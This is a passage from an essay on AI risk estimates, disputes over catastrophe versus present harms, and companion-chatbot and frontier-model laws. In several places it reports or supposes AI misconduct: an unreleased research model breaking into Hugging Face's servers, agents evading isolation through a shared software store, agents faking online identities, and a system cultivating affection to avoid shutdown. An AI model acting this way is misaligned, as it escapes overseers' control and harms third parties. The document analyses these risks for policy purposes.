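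Carlsmith reached his estimate by breaking the misalignment argument into six claims about the world by 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. People will be able to build highly capable systems that plan and understand how power would help them (65 per cent).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems safely than to build unsafe ones that look attractive enough to use (40 per cent).
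4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. The result will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

By May 2022, a year after he published the draft, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the probabilities he multiplies change the product a lot. If both of the 40 per cent figures were 60, it would be about 12 per cent. When he tried low and high values for every claim, it ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. He admits that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent partly with his mood.

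He also warns that the number of steps can bias the answer. Someone reluctant to go above 80 per cent for any claim will end up at 33 per cent after five claims and 11 per cent after ten. A catastrophe could also happen without all six claims being true, and his figure leaves out misuse and people who use obedient AI to take power.

### Why these numbers are weak evidence

The survey answers are inconsistent. In 2023, researchers asked about the chance of extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI gave a higher median and mean than those asked about the chance from AI in general. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the chance from it can't be higher than the chance from all the ways combined. In the latest round, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable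 until 2098.

Seeing examples can affect people's estimates even more than the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million after they saw the odds of other rare events.

The answer also depends on who takes part. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to an almost identical question before the event began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who go to a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than average. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in its latest round replied, and researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

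*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning more might make them worry more, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study the subject. Carlsmith similarly notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who share his concern.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models agreed with one another much more than human experts do, probably because they had all learned from text that quotes the same surveys, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

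The estimates became even harder to compare in September 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave the period as "this decade", which is less than half as long. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50 per cent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these three figures would not make sense, because they differ in the periods they cover and the conditions they assume.

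The word "catastrophic" causes the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But one of its examples of a catastrophe is a $100 billion loss, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

Forecasters usually earn trust through a record of similar predictions, but nobody has such a record for human extinction. Forecasters' record on AI progress is not encouraging. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI reached it in July 2025. Superforecasters don't always expect slower progress than experts. In spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts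 expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The estimates show that many informed people don't consider the risk negligible, but we can't tell from them whether it is closer to 0.4 per cent or 40 per cent.

### Will people have time to correct mistakes?

Much of the disagreement is about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. A better model doesn't change much until companies build products with it and organisations learn to use them. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, such as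 in hospitals, which have good reasons to be careful.

They also think people can control AI without first giving it perfect goals. A company can limit what a system is allowed to do, monitor it, and use simpler software to stop it when something goes wrong.

Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are adopting AI much faster than this history suggests, often without waiting for their employers to reorganise. AI that helps build better AI also needs only one user, its developer.

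The attack on Hugging Face supports part of each view. Slow adoption gave no protection, because the attack happened during a test, but better monitoring and tighter permissions would have limited the damage. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to replace workers gradually, and it would make a coup harder, but it does little to stop an attacker who needs only one copy of a model.

### Disputes that evidence could settle

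In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to identify guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. The optimists and pessimists disagreed about extinction and jobs mainly because they differed over forecasts and over cause and effect. Differences over values and definitions played a much larger part in their disagreements about relationships with machines.

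Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. By contrast, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, has evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute that evidence, but he doubts that a relationship with a machine is the kind of good that lonely people want.

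The guests on one podcast don't represent everyone in these debates, and language models did the classifying. Still, the contrast makes sense, because evidence could in principle settle the argument about extinction, though perhaps too late to be useful, whereas even perfect data on loneliness wouldn't settle whether a chatbot can be a real friend.

### When a small chance matters more

One way to compare an unlikely disaster with a likely smaller harm is to multiply each by its probability. Here is an invented example. One danger has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and another is certain to do as much harm as a million deaths. The expected harm of the first is

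0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 deaths,

which is 80 times that of the second. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would still give about 30 million, so in this example the gap between them and the experts makes no difference to the ranking. The two dangers are equal when the chance of extinction is 1 in 8,000. At one in a million, the expected harm is only 8,000 deaths, and the certain harm is far worse.

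*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that a loss on this scale deserves attention even if it is improbable. But someone who doubts the 1 per cent estimate might think there is only one chance in ten that the reasoning behind it is sound, and no danger otherwise. The expected harm then falls to 8 million deaths, which is still more than the certain harm. If they give the reasoning one chance in 100, it falls to 800,000, and the certain harm becomes the greater concern.

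A stricter approach is to ignore tiny probabilities altogether. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. Under that rule, a risk of 1 per cent or even 0.38 per cent would still count. But the result depends on the period considered. A risk of 1 in 1,000 over a century is above Buffon's limit, but it is only about 1 in 100,000 in any one year, so a government that applied the rule to each year separately would never act on it.

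Distrust of tiny probabilities matters most when people count future generations. If extinction also prevented 8 trillion future lives, the two dangers would be equal at a probability of about 1 in 8 million. Almost nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 8 million from zero, and anyone could demand attention by inventing a disaster with enough victims. The case for taking AI catastrophe seriously is much stronger if it rests on a chance of around 1 per cent than if it depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number of lives.

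The larger expected harm isn't always the better one to work on, either. Suppose a programme could halve the certain harm, preventing the equivalent of 500,000 deaths. If the same money could reduce the chance of extinction from 1 to 0.9 per cent, it would prevent 8 million expected deaths, but a reduction to only 0.999 per cent would prevent 80,000. Nobody can tell from an estimate of a catastrophe's likelihood how much a given safeguard would reduce it.

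### How one danger can feed another

Calculations like these treat the dangers as separate, but harms from machines' resemblance to humans could make a catastrophe more likely. In a mild example, users attached to GPT-4o protested and helped to delay the retirement of a flawed model. A misaligned system that could predict this effect might make people fond of it as an easy way to avoid being switched off. Nobody has shown that any system has done this on purpose.

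In Carlsmith's account, a persuasive system that sought power could lobby against monitoring, help sympathetic politicians or spread mistrust so that people couldn't organise a response. It could also gain much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want.

LeCun thinks people will have AI assistants at least as clever as the system trying to persuade them, and that these will block its messages much as a spam filter does. This could work well against outside attackers but would fail if the assistant itself were the problem, and people who accept most of a chatbot's wrong answers would struggle to notice.

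Smaller harms might even cause a catastrophe by themselves. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones, in which harms that look merely social or ethical build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that even AI without superhuman abilities could raise the risk of catastrophe from other sources. For example, a public that no longer believed any recording or official statement might respond badly to a pandemic that had nothing to do with AI.

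Suppose a society in a severe crisis collapses only if its news media, economy and government all fail together. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If deepfakes, job losses and political manipulation raise each figure to 20 per cent, the chance of collapse rises 64-fold to 1 in 125, even though no single change looks disastrous.

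The weakness of this theory is that societies also correct harms. Carlsmith expects serious AI failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he notes that nuclear accidents contributed to cuts in the use of nuclear power. Kasirzadeh's argument holds only if harms build up faster than people correct them, and nobody knows where the thresholds are. The argument is most convincing for harms that damage people's means of correcting problems, such as trustworthy information.

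### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In May 2023, many prominent AI researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, agreeing that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them.

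Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people, some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they read.

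This is good evidence that one fear doesn't drive out the other in readers' minds, at least in the short term. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. Freire and colleagues point out that it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

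*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at the wider debate and found the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms largely unsupported. Attention to present harms had not fallen as talk of extinction grew, and in some cases it had risen. Some distraction is still possible, because attention might have risen even more without the talk of extinction.

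## Do the same laws and safeguards deal with both?

Mostly they don't. Lawmakers have written some rules for chatbots that behave like friends, and these apply to a companion app however weak its model is. Other rules cover frontier models, the most capable general models, and a model falls under them mainly because of how much computation went into training it.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Who checks |
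|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures, from 15 July 2026 | A simulated personality that keeps up an emotional interaction with the public | Don't foster dependence, offer minors no virtual partners, assess safety | Provincial internet regulators, app stores |
| California's SB 243, from January 2026, and Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | A chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Have a suicide protocol, correct any impression that it is human, limit children's use | Injured users who sue, prosecutors, later auditors |
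| EU AI Act's chatbot rule, from 2 August 2026 | A system meant to interact with people | Tell people it is AI unless that is obvious | Mostly national authorities |
| EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules, from 2 August 2025 | A general-purpose model with very advanced capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure it against theft | The European Commission's AI Office |
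| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents | The state's emergency office receives reports, the attorney general sues |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator |
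| Developers' own thresholds | Results of capability tests | Add safeguards or restrict release | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |

Illinois's SB 315 also concerns frontier models.

### Rules about resemblance

China's Measures don't apply to customer service, work assistants, teaching or research tools unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, sets out providers' duties. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. For users of any age, they may not make replacing human company a goal of the service, or indulge people so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous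 use. They must also let people leave when they ask to, which should stop the messages De Freitas and colleagues studied that press users to stay when they say goodbye.

A provider has to file a safety assessment when it launches such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum, for harm to someone's life or health, at about US$30,000. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much stronger reason to comply than the fines.

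The largest companies acted quickly. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen, assistants with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, gave about ten days' notice before shutting down the characters their users had created. Some people had modelled theirs on dead relatives. But Doubao's maker, ByteDance, directed its users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built around such characters. Smaller companion apps kept running. Nobody yet knows whether the rules reduced people's dependence on these characters or only shifted it to other apps.

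The companies didn't change their general assistants, although a writing assistant can also become a confidant, as GPT-4o did for some people. The Measures are unclear about when this counts as a continuing emotional interaction. Dong and Wang (2026) also criticise the definitions in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* and want regulators to consider people's mental state when deciding who is vulnerable.

California's definition may cover more general assistants, because it depends on what a chatbot is capable of. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, excludes bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A chatbot that helps with spreadsheets but also discusses a user's divorce could therefore count. Operators of covered chatbots must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, and must say that the chatbot isn't human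 if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law for children, named after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, or from expressing romantic interest. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who uses apps from three companies could still spend six hours a day on them.

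The timing also appears to leave a gap. SB 243 requires break reminders every three hours for known minors. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), the new law removes the old duties towards minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. The first independent audits aren't due until 2029 at the earliest.

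Adults get less protection in California. A company that doesn't check ages has to apply many of the children's protections to everyone, but one that does check can encourage an adult's dependence without breaking either law. China's approach is better here, at least on paper, because adults get lonely too.

The EU's chatbot rule requires much less. From 2 August 2026, companion and chatbot providers must disclose that their products aren't human, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The EU AI Act separately bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, but ordinary dependence might not meet that standard.

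### Rules about capability

The frontier laws use computation as a rough measure of capability because regulators can count it before anyone knows what a model can do. Better methods can produce the same capability with less computation, and a fixed threshold will then miss dangerous models. The EU partly deals with this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold.

SB 53 addresses large-scale harm. An analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the routes to such harm, including expert-level help with biological weapons, certain cyberattacks, and a model evading its developer's control. The law therefore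 covers misalignment and misuse, but it doesn't mention a leader who uses an obedient model to take power.

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, but a company with a weak framework makes fewer commitments that it could violate. Silberman and Craig (2025) contrast the law with proposals from 2024 that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. California has since moved back towards outside checks. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) describes laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. They cover independent organisations that evaluate AI models and a registry of auditors who must be financially independent of the companies they audit.

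Developers' own thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, depend on what a model can do in tests. This is a more direct measure of danger than the amount of computation used to train it, but developers mostly judge their own models.

### Pip and the research agent

Two invented systems can serve as examples. Pip is a cheap companion that remembers birthdays and tells users "I missed you." The other is an unnamed agent that designs and runs experiments for a large AI company, and only the company's staff can use it.

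A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of adjustable numbers in the model, multiplied by the number of text fragments it learns from. Pip has 8 billion adjustable numbers and learned from a trillion fragments:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 5 × 10²² operations.

That is about 200 times below the EU's threshold and 2,000 times below California's. The agent has a trillion adjustable numbers and learned from 50 trillion fragments, so its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both thresholds.

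All three resemblance rules apply to Pip, and none of the frontier laws do. In China, Pip's maker would have to assess it before launch and couldn't offer it to a 15-year-old as a girlfriend. In California, the maker would need a suicide-prevention protocol and, from July 2027, would have to follow the new limits for children. A lonely adult who gave up seeing friends for Pip would have some protection in China, but little in California or the EU beyond being told that Pip is an AI, which they probably already know. If Pip's maker rented a frontier model instead of using a small one, the model's developer would be responsible for catastrophic risks and Pip's maker for the relationship with the user.

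The companion rules don't cover the agent. SB 243 excludes bots used only for internal research, and Latham & Watkins think internal use probably falls outside China's Measures. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026) describes a separate Chinese regulatory development on AI agents.

The agent could also fall outside much of the EU's systemic-risk regime, even though it is well above the threshold. The duties apply to models that a company places on the market, and the Act's introductory text excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether an agent that designs the company's next product is essential to it.

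SB 53 does better, because it requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to CalMatters' digest of the law. But a company doesn't have to publish its report on a new model until it is about to make the model available to third parties, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. State officials might therefore know about the agent while the public doesn't.

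Suppose the agent then broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's unreleased research model did at Hugging Face. SB 53 requires a report if a loss of control causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody might meet neither condition. This seems to be the law's most serious gap, because harmless failures are the ones people can still learn from.

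An executive who ordered a secret copy of the agent that obeyed only her would be even harder to catch. Goodwin (2025) notes that SB 53 extends protections for whistleblowers, which could help an engineer who reported her. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the copy posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company had broken SB 53, but wouldn't have to prove either.

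### Design choices that affect both

Developers can also change the machines themselves. Some changes that make a companion safer would not make the research agent any safer, and a few might make a powerful system harder to control.

Disclosure is most useful against impersonation, which depends on a false identity. It does less about attachment, since most people who love a chatbot know it is a machine. Freire and colleagues suggest that people may respond to fluent language as if it came from a human-like mind even when they know a machine produced it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labeling a chatbot did not make it less persuasive. A misaligned agent that wanted to trick someone would leave the label off, much as the agents in AISI's tests invented online identities. A rule that agents must identify themselves could still help, because an agent caught posing as a person would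 give its developers an unambiguous warning.

Making a chatbot's language less emotional should reduce attachment, but it probably wouldn't do much about misplaced trust, which depends more on how competent the chatbot seems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes a 2024 warning from OpenAI that a human-like voice might make misplaced trust worse. Removing the voice or the affectionate phrases would not change a model's ability to hack or plan.

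How a company complies also matters, because training a model to deny having feelings might make it less honest in general, though nobody has tested this directly. Adam's Law covers claims *to have* emotions but doesn't require denials, so a company could comply by using a separate filter to remove those claims before a child sees them. This would avoid retraining the model's character. Developers could also still read the original text, which would be useful if a model's expressions of panic or distress sometimes coincide with bad reasoning, as they seemed to when Gemini played Pokémon.

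Limits on memory look more promising for both groups. A companion that forgets each conversation can't easily build a relationship, and an agent that forgets can't easily carry out a plan over several weeks. But OpenAI's agents got around their isolation by leaving messages in a shared software store, so developers would have to control every place where an agent can write.

Forgetting also creates risks. A chatbot with no memory wouldn't know that the person asking about painkillers had talked about suicide the day before. An attacker could divide a dangerous project into twenty innocent-looking questions and ask each in a new conversation. Developers can reduce both problems by keeping records that a safety monitor can read and the chatbot can't, though this gives users less privacy. Adam's Law partly allows for this, because its limit on memory doesn't apply to information needed to keep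 a child safe.

There is little evidence for memory limits. The four-week trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI didn't vary whether the chatbot remembered anything. California's precaution is reasonable, and operators could test whether it works by comparing children whose parents turned memory back on with similar children whose parents didn't. A randomised trial with adults would provide better evidence, since parents who change the settings may differ in other ways from those who don't.

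The difference between the two groups of dangers is clearest with non-agentic systems, such as the proposed Scientist AI. A system that only answers questions has fewer ways to seize control than one that can send emails, spend money and run code. But Pip doesn't need any of those abilities to make someone dependent on it. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy while she talked to a program that could only rearrange her sentences.

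A rule about withdrawing a system has to account for both users' attachment to it and dangerous flaws in it. China's Measures require providers to notify users before ending a service, or promptly afterwards when advance notice isn't possible. They also require a provider that discovers a major safety risk to restrict or suspend the service. A provider could follow these rules and still leave some users distraught, so it would need crisis support ready before switching the service off.
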